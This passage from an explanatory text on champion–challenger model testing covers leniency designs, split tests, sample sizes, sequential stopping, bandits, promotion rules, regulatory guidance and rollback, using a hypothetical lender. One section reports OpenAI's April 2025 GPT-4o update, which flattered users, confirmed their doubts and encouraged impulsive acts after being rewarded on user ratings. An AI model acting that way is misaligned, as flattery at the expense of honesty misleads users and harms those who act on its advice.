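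*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency to test a model. The lender starts with the lenient officer's 800 loans, which all have labels, so none have to be guessed. The challenger then refuses the 100 loans it rates as riskiest. If 28 of those had defaulted, the remaining 700 contain 32 defaults. The strict officer had 40 at the same approval rate, so the challenger has done better.

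The method does not work for applicants whom even the lenient officer refuses. The bail study *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* had the same problem with defendants whom every judge would jail. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), the study simulated those defendants' behaviour under several assumptions about information that the judges had seen but the data did not record.

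Leniency designs need assignment that is as good as random, which fails if a supervisor sends difficult files to the strictest officer. The officer must also affect repayment only through the decision. If the lenient officer helps borrowers plan their budgets, some of the difference in defaults comes from that help. The 20% figure also relies on the assumption that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. When many officers each handle few files, the estimate is also biased because an officer's measured leniency includes the decision on the file under study, so one strong application makes the officer look more lenient. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues therefore recommend an estimator that leaves out each case's own decision when it measures leniency.

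Applying the 20% figure to everyone with similar recorded facts requires a stronger assumption, roughly that the unrecorded facts that lead the officers to different decisions are unrelated to the risk of default. Chen and colleagues consider this too strong for many uses and calculate bounds instead. In the example, the lenient officer's 200 refused applicants could include anywhere from 0 to 200 defaulters, so the rate for all 1,000 is between 6% and 26%. The strict officer's pile gives 4% to 34%. Both piles have the same true rate, so it must lie in the range common to both, 6% to 26%. A range this wide will seldom show which of two models is better. Differences in leniency are also of little use to a lender whose champion makes nearly every decision, except for the applications that it hands over to staff.

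### Live split tests and canary releases

In a live split test, both models operate in the same economy, and random assignment gives them similar applicants on average, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would explain must come from the models. The test also captures what a replay misses, such as borrowers who decline the offer or employees who misread a new report. It gives labels only for approved loans, but those now include loans to people the champion would have refused.

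A canary release also gives the new version to a small random group first, but its purpose is to catch a harmful change quickly. Software compares this group with users of the old version, and a stop rule cancels the release if something gets worse. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) describe how Netflix does this in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*. One measure is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. The average delay can stay the same while a few users wait much longer, so the test checks for changes anywhere in the distribution. It also stops when any remaining difference would be too small to matter.

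In a canary release, the lender might give the challenger 1% of applications for a week. Its stop rules could end the release if the challenger crashes, responds too slowly, or approves less than 65% or more than 75% of applications. A challenger that passes may still choose bad borrowers, because nobody defaults within a week. The lender would then run a live split test for long enough to measure defaults.

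When employees make the final decision with a model's help, assigning cases at random may not be enough. An officer who sees the challenger's output on half of her files may start to judge the other half differently. If she does, her decisions on the two halves can become more alike, and the test then understates the challenger's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) analyses this problem for judges and compares randomising only the cases with randomising the decision-makers as well.

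### How many loans a test needs

The lender hopes that the challenger will lower the default rate among approved loans from 5% to 4.5%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The number of approved loans needed for each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

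The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.045, the bracket is 0.0905, the squared difference is 0.000025, and n is about 28,400. The lender approves about 7,000 loans a month, so an even split takes about 8 months. If it limits the challenger to a tenth of cases, the test needs about 15,000 loans from the challenger and 136,000 from the champion, which takes about 22 months. The uneven split takes longer because the champion's extra loans only partly make up for the challenger's smaller number.

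The last loans then need another year to mature, so the lender gets a result after about 20 months with an even split, and after almost three years if the challenger gets a tenth of the loans. By then the applicants may have changed, and developers may have built a better challenger. The size of the expected improvement matters most. A fall from 5% to 4% would need only about 6,700 loans per model, whereas halving the expected difference from half a point to a quarter of a point would roughly quadruple the number of loans needed.

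A challenger can lower its default rate by approving fewer people, so the lender should also compare profit per application. The lender should count every application under the model it was randomly assigned to, even if an officer later changed the decision or the applicant withdrew. Leaving such cases out would make the two groups different again. Karlan and Zinman followed this rule in Manila for loans that people never took up.

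### Looking at the results early

A manager who has to wait 20 months will want to check the figures sooner. The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single look at the end. Each earlier look is another chance for z to exceed 1.96 by luck, and a lender that stops as soon as this happens won't collect the later data that might have reversed the result. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), five looks at tosses of a fair coin raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 16.5%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated 100 looks at two identical groups and found a rate of 37.6%.

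Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence. In a group sequential design, the lender fixes the number of looks in advance and sets a higher threshold for each. With five equally spaced looks, it can require a z of 2.41 at every look. It can also lower the threshold from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last, which makes an early stop very unlikely but leaves the final threshold only slightly higher than it would be with a single look.

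Anytime-valid tests let the lender check the results whenever it likes. One kind works like a bet against the idea that the models are equal. The bettor starts with one dollar and plays at odds that would be fair if the models were equal. In that case, the chance that the bettor's money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. A lender that declares a difference only when the money reaches 20 dollars therefore keeps its risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. Such tests had false alarm rates of about 2% and 3% in the two simulations, but they usually need more data to detect a real improvement.

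Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, prefer a limited number of planned looks because they are more efficient. They warn that the standard thresholds assume each new batch of data is independent of the last, but daily measurements on online platforms are strongly correlated. For loans, an early look also includes only the quickest defaults, so it favours a challenger whose borrowers default later, even if they default just as often.

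*Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation* (2025) applied different stopping rules to 345 real online experiments. Checking results early without adjusting for the repeated looks would have led to 78 launches, but 50 of those new versions would have shown no clear effect if the experiment had run to its planned end. An always-valid rule would have led to 32 launches, of which 17 would have shown no clear effect or a harmful one. The rule limits how often a useless change wins, and those 17 are only 5% of the 345 experiments. But when most changes are useless, a large share of the winners can still be false.

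### Shifting cases towards the better model

A fixed split keeps sending cases to the worse model until the test ends. A multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines, changes the shares as results arrive. The simplest version, epsilon-greedy, uses the model with the best record most of the time and picks one at random for the rest, say 10% of cases. McClendon, Venkatesh and Morinelli (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Model Deployment*, also describe the upper confidence bound method, which always uses the model with the highest value of

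ŝ + c √(ln t / N)

Here ŝ is the model's measured performance, N is the number of times the system has used that model, t is the total number of uses across all models, and c sets the amount of exploration. With c = 0.1, a champion that has scored 0.70 over 10,000 uses gets 0.703. A challenger that has scored 0.68 over 100 uses gets 0.710, so the system tries it next. As the challenger's N grows, its bonus shrinks, and if its performance stays at 0.68, the system returns to the champion.

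Bandits help when labels arrive quickly, there are several candidates and the worst candidate does little damage. McClendon and colleagues, who work for a consultancy, used wage and fraud data to simulate six ways of choosing models, and found that bandits did as well as the usual methods or better. But the simulated bandits got feedback after each batch. If a lender's labels take twelve months to arrive, a bandit would have no feedback for the first year, and after that it would be adapting to borrowers from a year earlier.

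Changing the shares can also bias the comparison. For example, a lender might test two equally good models over two months, with 4% of loans defaulting in the first and 8% in the second. The challenger approves 700 of the 7,000 loans in the first month and 3,500 of the 7,000 in the second. Its overall default rate is 7.3% and the champion's is 5.4%, only because more of the challenger's loans came from the bad month. The lender can avoid this by comparing the models within each month, or by recording each assignment probability and weighting by it as before.

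### Random assignment when errors hurt people

The usual defence of a live split test is that nobody yet knows which model is better. If so, an applicant assigned to the challenger is at no known disadvantage, and switching everyone over based on a replay would expose more people to an untested model. The defence is weaker for random approvals, because the lender has reason to expect more of those borrowers to default. In Monedo's random sample, two out of three borrowers fell at least three months behind on their payments. A bad loan costs the lender money and can leave the borrower with debts and a damaged credit record.

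The Manila experiment also refused people at random, including about 15% of those in the upper band. Neither applicants nor loan officers knew that chance played a part. The researchers surveyed applicants 11 to 22 months later, also without telling them about the experiment. People assigned a loan were better able to cope with risk, but had fewer paid employees and scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index of well-being, a difference that could easily be chance. Random approval therefore does not always leave an applicant better off than random refusal. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) studied a digital lender in Nigeria that approved some applicants it would normally have refused.

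Organisations can reduce the possible harm without giving up the experiment. The lender could randomise only near its threshold, keep the extra loans small, and never refuse anyone whom the champion would approve. It could also tell applicants that chance decides a few cases. These measures help less when an error is irreversible or harms someone outside the experiment, as when a released defendant attacks a stranger. In court cases, the random assignment of judges gives researchers some of the same evidence without adding risk.

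### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, passed a live split test, but OpenAI had to withdraw it within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, as well as flattering users, the model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

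The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, along with safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. Experts also talked to the model, and a small number of users received it in a live split test. The offline results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, though their concerns were more about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch checks did not test for it. It chose the favourable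 numbers over the experts' impressions and launched the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week.

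The live test measured users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and how they used the model. These measures can show whether someone liked an answer, but a user pleased to be told that a reckless plan is brilliant may give the answer a thumbs-up and suffer the consequences a week later. The model passed the test, but the ratings were not an independent check because OpenAI had used the same kind of feedback to reward the model in training. A larger sample would only have made OpenAI more certain of the same wrong conclusion, and a canary release with stop rules based on these measures would probably not have stopped the rollout either.

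In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, it said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch checks, improve its live tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the live split test looks good. It did not specify how many testers must object, or how strongly, to block a launch despite good test results.

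## Deciding whether and when to replace the champion

Suppose the lender finishes its live split test with about 28,400 approved loans for each model. 5% of the champion's loans defaulted, compared with 4.5% of the challenger's. The improvement is half a percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.15 to 0.85 points. Whether this justifies promoting the challenger depends on the lender's rule, which it should choose before seeing the result.

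### Three promotion rules

| Rule | What the lender requires | Outcome here |
|---|---|---|
| Better by any amount | A measured improvement above zero | Promote |
| Better by a margin of 0.2 points | The whole interval above 0.2 | Keep the champion |
| No worse by more than 0.2 points (non-inferiority) | The whole interval above −0.2 | Promote |

Promoting any challenger that scores higher makes sense when labels arrive quickly and a change is easy to make and reverse, as on a website that reorders its search results every night. If switching has no drawbacks, the model with the better record is the better choice, even when the evidence is weak. But when the two models are equally good, this rule will replace the champion by chance about half the time.

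A margin suits organisations for which each change is expensive or disruptive. The lender has to pay for validation and engineering, its loan officers have to learn where the new model fails, and some customers become regression cases. A very small improvement does not justify this. Some organisations apply the margin only to the measured difference. The lender's challenger, with a difference of 0.5 points, would pass that test. Requiring the whole interval to exceed the margin also guards against a difference that is due to chance, but it needs more data.

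A non-inferiority test, which is standard in drug trials, suits a challenger that has some advantage other than accuracy. It may be cheaper to run or easier to explain to applicants, or the supplier may be about to withdraw the old model. The lender then only needs to know that the challenger isn't much less accurate. Finding "no significant difference" doesn't show that. With 1,000 loans per model and a 5% default rate for both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends 1.9 points either way, so the challenger's true default rate could be nearly 2 points higher. To show that an equally good challenger is no more than half a point worse, with the usual 80% power, the lender would need about 29,800 loans per model.

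Small permitted losses can also add up. If the lender promoted five challengers in a row, each with a default rate 0.2 percentage points higher than the champion it replaced, the default rate would rise from 5% to 6%. The lender can guard against this by also comparing each challenger with one fixed older model.

A replacement rule can combine several measures. *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal–Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) uses such a rule for models that forecast temperatures, pressures and flows in a laboratory loop built like a pressurised-water reactor. The challenger must have a lower average error than the champion, and it must not cross the warning threshold more often, make worse extreme errors, or produce more forecasts that software has to pull back into a physically plausible range. Allowing no deterioration on those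 last three measures is strict when the measurements are noisy. If a challenger were exactly as good as the champion on all three, and the random errors were independent, it would look no worse on all of them only about one time in eight. Allowing a small margin on each would reject fewer good challengers.

### The value of switching

Waiting gives a lender more evidence but leaves less time to earn money from a better model. Digalakis and colleagues analyse this trade-off for a challenger that uses a new source of data, such as an applicant's bank transactions. Old files don't contain this data, so the challenger starts with few training cases and improves as more arrive. At each review, the lender can switch to the challenger, discard it for good, or keep collecting data.

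They call the challenger's average advantage per case the gap, G(t), where t is the time of the review. The gap is in money and leaves out the cost of the new data. It is negative if the challenger is still worse than the champion. Compared with discarding the challenger at that point, switching is worth

ΔV(t) = n(T − t)(G(t) − c) − S

Here n is the number of cases a month, T the number of months in the planning period, c the running cost per case and S the one-off cost of switching.

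The hypothetical lender has 10,000 applications a month and plans for 24 months. The new data cost 1 dollar per application, and switching costs 200,000 dollars. In the first six months of data, the lender earns 4 dollars more per application with the challenger than with the champion, or 3 dollars more after paying for the new data. If the lender switches then, the remaining 18 months make the switch worth 10,000 × 18 × 3 − 200,000 = 340,000 dollars. If it switches at month 18, only six months remain, and it loses 20,000 dollars.

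Waiting for labels could easily delay the decision to replace the champion. Digalakis and colleagues do not include a delay between a case and its outcome, but a lender that needs six months of loans and waits a year for each label will not have all the labels until month 18. By then, a challenger can be clearly better than the champion but still not worth installing.

The same formula gives a margin for the promotion rule. To break even, the gap must be at least c + S / (n(T − t)), which is 2.11 dollars at month 6 and 4.33 dollars at month 18. The required gap grows because less time remains to recover the cost of the new model.

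### Why the learning curve sets the timing

If the gap stayed at 4 dollars, waiting would never help. The reason to wait is that the challenger may improve. Digalakis and colleagues describe this with a common form of learning curve:

G(t) = g* − g₀N^(−α)

N is the number of cases collected so far with the new data, and g* is the gap the challenger would approach with unlimited data. g₀ describes how far behind the challenger starts, and α describes how fast it catches up. Suppose α is 1 and the lender's gap after t months is 5.33 − 8/t dollars, which reaches 4 dollars at month 6, as before. The total now also includes the 1 dollar per application that the lender pays during testing.

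| Month of switch | Gap per case | Months left | Gain before costs | Gain after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2.67 | 21 | $560,000 | $120,000 |
| 6 | $4.00 | 18 | $720,000 | $280,000 |
| 12 | $4.67 | 12 | $560,000 | $120,000 |
| 18 | $4.89 | 6 | $293,000 | −$147,000 |

The total at month 6 is 60,000 dollars lower than the earlier figure because it includes the cost of six months of data that the lender has bought. That cost is relevant to deciding whether to start a trial, but not whether to end one, because by then the money is spent whether or not the lender switches.

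Every row subtracts the same costs, 240,000 dollars for 24 months of data and 200,000 dollars for the switch, so they don't affect which month is best. If the switch cost 500,000 dollars, the best month would still be the sixth, but the lender would lose 20,000 dollars overall and should never have started the trial. The best month depends on how fast the challenger learns. If it learned faster, with a gap of 5.33 − 2/t dollars, the best month would be the third.

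This division assumes that data cost the same before and after the switch, and that the lender values money now and later equally. If the lender values later money less, a higher switching cost can also justify a longer wait. The cost of repeated retraining depends on timing too, and in the study's experiments, the best time to switch came earlier when training costs were higher.

For long planning periods, the best waiting time grows in proportion to T^(1/(1+α)), where T is the length of the period. With α at 1, quadrupling T doubles the wait. If learning is slower, with α at 0.5, the wait quadruples when T is eight times as long.

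### Deciding without knowing the curve

A real lender has only noisy measurements of the gap and can't see its future values. Digalakis and colleagues compare three kinds of rule for this situation. A one-shot rule tests the challenger once, on a date fixed in advance. A greedy rule tests it repeatedly and acts as soon as the current result is clear enough. A look-ahead rule also estimates how fast the gap is growing and keeps testing if a later switch might be worth more.

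On the lender's curve, a greedy rule can stop much too soon. At month 2 the gap is 1.33 dollars, so switching then would leave the lender 127,000 dollars worse off than discarding. A lender that was certain of this figure and did not consider later months would discard a challenger that could have earned it 280,000 dollars in total.

Suppose instead that the lender reviews the gap every three months and extends the latest trend in a straight line. The gap rose from 2.67 dollars at month 3 to 4 dollars at month 6, so the lender projects 5.33 dollars at month 9. Fifteen months at 5.33 dollars would bring in 800,000 dollars before costs, compared with 720,000 from switching at month 6, so the lender waits. At month 9 the true gap is only 4.44 dollars, and the new, flatter trend no longer justifies waiting. The lender switches and ends up with 227,000 dollars after costs, compared with 280,000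 if it had switched at month 6. Because learning curves flatten, projecting in a straight line leads the lender to switch somewhat late.

The researchers tried the rules on 705,302 Lending Club loans from 2014 to 2017. The champion used seven facts about each loan, such as income and credit score, and was trained on 189,250 cases. They reviewed the challenger, which used 29 facts, at up to eight points as its collected data grew from 500 to 127,500 loans, and repeated the exercise on 30 samples.

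The best time to switch was around the fourth review in a setting with a logistic regression that was costly to train, and around the sixth in a setting with a cheaply trained model built from many decision trees. A one-shot test at the fourth review did well in the first setting but much worse in the second, and one-shot tests at the first or last review lost money in both. The greedy rule was erratic and sometimes discarded a good challenger because early measurements were noisy. A look-ahead rule that allowed for measurement error consistently came close to the results of perfect foresight.

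The look-ahead rule could still lose money when there was little to gain from switching. When data cost ten times as much, switching to the logistic regression was barely profitable even with perfect foresight. The rule switched less than one review later than perfect foresight on average, but it made a loss, probably largely because it had paid for training at every review.

The simpler logistic regression was usually worth more than the tree-based model, since it learned faster and stayed ahead at every review. But the study's design favours switching in general. The researchers removed three variables, including the loan's interest rate, to make the rules' behaviour easier to see, and this widened the gap between challenger and champion. They also assumed that each gain in AUC was worth a fixed amount of money. And they treated each loan's outcome as known as soon as the loan entered the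 sequence, although the loans ran for three or five years. A real lender can learn more from how the rules compared than from the dates on which they switched models.

### The champion as it stands today

The champion may also improve while the challenger trains. A model built in January may have had its probabilities recalibrated in June, or may be updated slightly with each new label. If developers compare a new challenger with the January version, they credit the challenger with improvements the champion already has. Customers would lose the champion's updates if the challenger replaced it, so the fair comparison is with the current champion, including any adjusted thresholds.

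*Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (Dutta, 2026) tests Shadow Before Swap, a policy built on this comparison. The models forecast whether the price of a cryptocurrency future will fall, stay about the same or rise over the next five minutes. The main test replays 48 weeks of data from the exchange Binance for eight cryptocurrencies and two types of contract, with three random starting points for each combination. Each of the resulting 48 champions faces 11 challengers.

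For each challenge, the software copies the entire champion and retrains the copy on the previous 28 days of data. The copy then runs in shadow beside the champion for a week, and both keep making small updates as labels arrive. At the end, the copy replaces the champion if its average log loss is at least 0.0001 lower. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

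The policy promoted 114 of the 528 challengers. Dutta compared it with three alternatives, running each from start to finish because every promotion changes the model the next challenger starts from.

| Alternative | Reduction in log loss with Shadow Before Swap | Weeks in which it did better |
|---|---|---|
| Install every retrained model at once | 0.147% | 39 of 48 |
| Wait the same week, then install every one | 0.076% | 34 of 48 |
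| Never retrain fully, only make small updates | 0.043% | 38 of 48 |

These gains are consistent but very small. Compared with never retraining, the typical probability given to the correct outcome rose by less than 0.02 percentage points, from about 34.5%. Every 95% interval was above zero, and the direction was the same for all three random starting points in both halves of the test. The table also implies that installing every retrained model, with or without the week's wait, was worse than never fully retraining. A team that compared its retrained models only with an old frozen copy could have missed this.

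The margin made little difference to accuracy. When Dutta replayed the test with no margin, the policy promoted 122 challengers and did slightly better. With a margin five times the original, it promoted 97 and did slightly worse. A small margin can therefore save some of the work of replacing models with almost no loss of accuracy.

In 74% of cases in the second half of the test, the one-week trial correctly indicated whether the challenger would outperform the champion over the next three weeks. The trial helped most in a separate test with a kind of model that the retraining procedure did not suit. There, installing every retrained model raised the log loss from about 1.07 to more than 12. Shadow Before Swap rejected 236 of 240 challengers and kept the log loss at about 1.07, slightly worse than never retraining.

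A lender can use the same comparison but would need a longer timetable. The price of a future is known five minutes after the forecast, whatever the model predicted, but a one-week trial of loans would take more than a year to score and would leave refused applications without labels. The replay covered 13 million examples, enough to detect differences too small to see in 7,000 loans a month. Because it was a replay, Dutta's forecasts had no effect on the market, and the study does not claim any trading profit. The finding most likely to carry over to lending is that a freshly trained model can be worse than a well-maintained old one.

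### Who may authorise a promotion

A developer who has spent months on a challenger has an interest in seeing it promoted. SR 26-2, the 2026 guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve and other regulators, addresses this through "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. It advises banks to define who is responsible for each activity and to look out for conflicts of interest, such as those between developers and validators, but it does not specify a committee or a signature.

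At the lender, the developer might propose a promotion, and a validator with the power to block it might check the evidence. The head of lending, who is accountable for the losses, would then approve it. If the validator can only delay a promotion by a day, they have independence and expertise but lack the third element, standing.

SR 26-2 also describes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with actual outcomes. If the errors exceed the bank's own thresholds, it may need to adjust or rebuild the model. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but the regulators accept exceptions, such as for urgent business needs. The bank should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and add controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. For example, the lender could limit an unvalidated challenger to small loans.

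The words "champion" and "challenger" do not appear in SR 26-2, although some vendors' material gives the impression that the guidance requires champion–challenger testing. For example, a machine-written summary on Endigest, based on a post by the software company Databricks, lists champion–challenger analysis among the requirements of effective challenge. The closest SR 26-2 comes is mentioning "benchmarking to other models" as one practical way to assess a model's design and including comparisons of alternative methods among possible tests. Effective challenge is easy to confuse with challenger testing, but it comes from a person who criticises a model, whereas a challenger is another model.

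The older guidance, SR 11-7, came closer to requiring such a test. The copy published by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011) calls for "parallel outcomes analysis" when a bank adjusts a model. The bank tests the forecasts of the original and adjusted versions against actual outcomes. If the adjusted version does not do better, it probably needs more changes before it replaces the original. The guidance sets no margin, so in effect any improvement is enough. SR 26-2 omits this passage and the older advice to review every model at least once a year.

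SR 26-2 is not binding. The regulators state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it, though they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. Promoting a model without a champion–challenger test would therefore not go against the guidance, but the bank would still have to answer for the consequences.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The regulators consider both too new and fast-changing to cover, and leave banks to decide on suitable controls. The principles apply to other AI models, including the lender's. According to the consultancy Protiviti (2026), the regulators have committed to publicly requesting information about generative and agentic AI in banking. SR 26-2 currently gives banks less guidance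 on replacing one version of a customer-service chatbot with another than on replacing a credit model.

Language-model agents can also take part in the decision. In the reactor-loop experiment, Lim and colleagues had five agents monitor the forecasts, diagnose errors and propose or veto changes. A challenger still had to pass the fixed numerical tests, so a persuasive but mistaken agent could not install a bad model by itself. The average error was 5.72 with the agents reviewing every step, compared with 6.54 under fixed rules alone and 7.06 for a model that never changed. The evidence that the agents helped is thin because there were only six paired runs, and the intervals for the different ways of adapting the model overlapped.

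### Changes approved in advance

The rules differ for medical devices in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve the promotion rule before the challenger exists. A manufacturer includes a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device that uses AI. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described there without a new application for each one. The FDA's current advice is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

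The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that every change must be consistent with the authorised plan and stay within the device's intended use. The FDA has authorised such plans.

For example, a company might sell software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and expect to retrain it each year with scans from more hospitals. Its plan could require each new version to find more strokes than the current one in a fixed set of scans, with no more than a one-point rise in false alarms. This requirement combines superiority on one measure with non-inferiority on another. The company can release a new version that passes, but it needs to go back to the FDA if it wants the software to detect tumours as well.

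The FDA's advice consists of recommendations too, but a manufacturer needs the agency's authorisation to sell the device, so the plan carries weight that SR 26-2 lacks. Fixing the criteria early also prevents anyone from choosing a convenient margin after seeing the results. However, a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the FDA also explains when a change still requires a new submission. A bank following SR 26-2 has more freedom to respond to something unexpected, but it can also more easily rationalise promoting a challenger.

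### Preparing for a rollback

A promotion rule will sometimes choose the wrong model, so the organisation needs to decide in advance what would make it restore the previous one. Some of these triggers can be automatic. Lim and colleagues' software returns to the last stable champion if the new one produces values that are not finite numbers, or if too many of its forecasts need correcting to stay physically plausible. They also designed a trigger for persistent critical errors but switched it off in the reported experiments, so the results do not show how well it works.

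A lender needs warning signs that appear long before the final labels. The OCC's 2011 guidance recommends early-warning measures for models with long forecast horizons, starting very shortly after a model is introduced. One such measure could be the number of borrowers who miss their first payment. If 1% normally do, the lender expects about 70 among a month's 7,000 loans, with a standard deviation of roughly 8. A trigger set at 95 would cause a false alarm in fewer than one month in 200. If the new champion raised the true rate to 1.5%, the count would reach the trigger in the first month about 85% of the time.

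A rise in missed payments could also come from a local factory closure, in which case a rollback would not help. The lender can check by leaving a small random share of applications with the old champion and comparing the two groups. With 5% of applications, the old champion would approve only about 350 loans a month, so the comparison would take several months to become informative. The lender should not wait for such a comparison when the failure is technical, and the engineer on duty should be able to roll back without calling the people who approved the promotion.

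Switching back too readily also causes trouble, because staff and customers have to adjust each time. Lim and colleagues use waiting periods to stop the software from making another change before the effects of the last one can be observed. An exception for outright failures makes sense, since a model that returns no usable numbers will not improve with time.

To roll back, the lender needs the old model's file, its thresholds, the software that prepares its inputs, and the data themselves. If the lender cancelled its contract with one of the old champion's data suppliers when it promoted the new model, the file is useless. Running the old champion as a shadow shows every day that it still works. If a model continually updates itself, a saved copy also stops learning. The copies in Dutta's experiment therefore include the model, the running averages used to scale its inputs, and the queue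 of forecasts awaiting labels. An old champion kept ready in this way could keep learning in the background.

Rolling back to the old model changes only future decisions. If the new champion approves loans with a default rate of 6% instead of 5%, it adds 70 defaults a month, which cost the lender $70,000 in losses and missed profit. If nobody notices for a year, the total is $840,000, and a rollback recovers none of it. The borrowers also still owe the money. Similarly, when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT users who had acted on its advice could not undo what they had done.

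Refusals are easier to repair, but only if the lender acts. It can run the old champion on everyone the faulty model refused and write to those the old model would have approved. By then, some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or lost the house or car they wanted to buy. The loans the faulty model approved remain in the data developers will use to build the next challenger. Unless each record shows which model made the decision, a developer may attribute the extra defaults to a change in the borrowers rather than a change in whom the lender approved.

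## Criteria for choosing which cases go to a person

An organisation needs a rule for choosing which of its champion's cases go to a person. It may want to pick the cases whose labels would most improve the next model, those the champion is most likely to get wrong, or those a person would handle better. These aims often lead to different choices. If reviewers supply the labels, the rule also determines what evidence the organisation will have for judging its next challenger.

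### Cases that would teach the model most

In active learning, software picks unlabelled cases, a person labels them, and a developer retrains the model with the newly labelled cases. This saves money when labels are expensive and the software can find cases more useful than a random sample.

Suppose an online platform has a model that sorts posts into acceptable, spam and harassment. It gives post X probabilities of 50%, 48% and 2%, and post Y 45%, 28% and 27%. The platform can pay a moderator to label one of them. Three common criteria use only these probabilities:

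| Criterion | Formula | Post X | Post Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence (highest value) | 1 − p₁ | 0.50 | 0.55 | Y |
| Margin (lowest value) | p₁ − p₂ | 0.02 | 0.17 | X |
| Entropy (highest value) | −Σ p log p | 0.78 | 1.07 | Y |

Here p₁ and p₂ are the highest and second-highest probabilities, and the logarithm is natural. X has the smallest margin because the model gives acceptable and spam nearly equal probabilities. Y has the highest entropy because all three labels are plausible. With only two labels, such as repaid and defaulted, all three criteria select the case whose probabilities are closest to 50%.

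Another approach is to train a committee of models, for example on different random samples of past cases, and look for cases on which they disagree. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) measures this with vote entropy:

vote entropy = −Σ (V / C) log(V / C)

V is the number of models that vote for a label, C is the size of the committee, and the sum runs over the labels. A 5–0 vote gives an entropy of 0, and a 3–2 vote gives 0.67. The models have to differ substantially, because near-duplicates can inflate the score. If five models vote 4–1, the entropy is 0.50. Adding three near-copies of the dissenting model makes the vote 4–4 and raises the entropy to 0.69, although the copies add no new information about the post.

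Expected error reduction estimates the benefit of a label directly:

expected errors after labelling x = Σ P(y | x) × E(x, y)

P(y | x) is the model's probability that case x has label y, and E(x, y) is the number of errors expected on the remaining cases after retraining with that label. Suppose the expected number of errors is now 100, and the model gives a certain post a 90% probability of being acceptable. If a moderator confirms that it is acceptable, the expected number falls only to 99, but if the post turns out to be spam, it falls to 60 because the label exposes a whole campaign. The average is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 60 = 95.1. A post with equal probabilities of being acceptable or spam that would leave 97 expected errors under either label is less useful, although its label is much less certain. The drawback of this method is that it takes a lot of computation, since with 1,000 candidate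 posts and three labels, the software has to retrain the model 3,000 times to choose one post.

### Chow's rule

Reviewers can also prevent errors in the cases at hand. The classical rule for this comes from Chow (1970), according to *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026). *Odds Law* (2026) states it with two costs, and it amounts to handing over a case when

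P(error) > cost of review / cost of an error

If a wrong decision about a post costs the platform $50 and a review costs $5, a moderator should see every post that the model has more than a 10% chance of getting wrong. If a wrong decision costs $500, the threshold falls to 1%. *Removable Defects* (2026) concludes that the threshold is an economic quantity and that operators must be able to move it when the stakes change.

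The hypothetical lender loses 900 dollars when it approves a defaulter and 100 when it refuses a good borrower. If a review costs 20 dollars and always gives the right answer, it is cheaper than approval when the probability of default is above 2.2%, and cheaper than refusal when that probability is below 80%. Review is most valuable at the lender's 10% threshold, where either automatic decision has an expected cost of 90 dollars. At a 50% probability of default, where entropy is highest, refusal has an expected cost of only 50 dollars. A lender that used entropy to pick applications would therefore have its officers review less valuable cases first.

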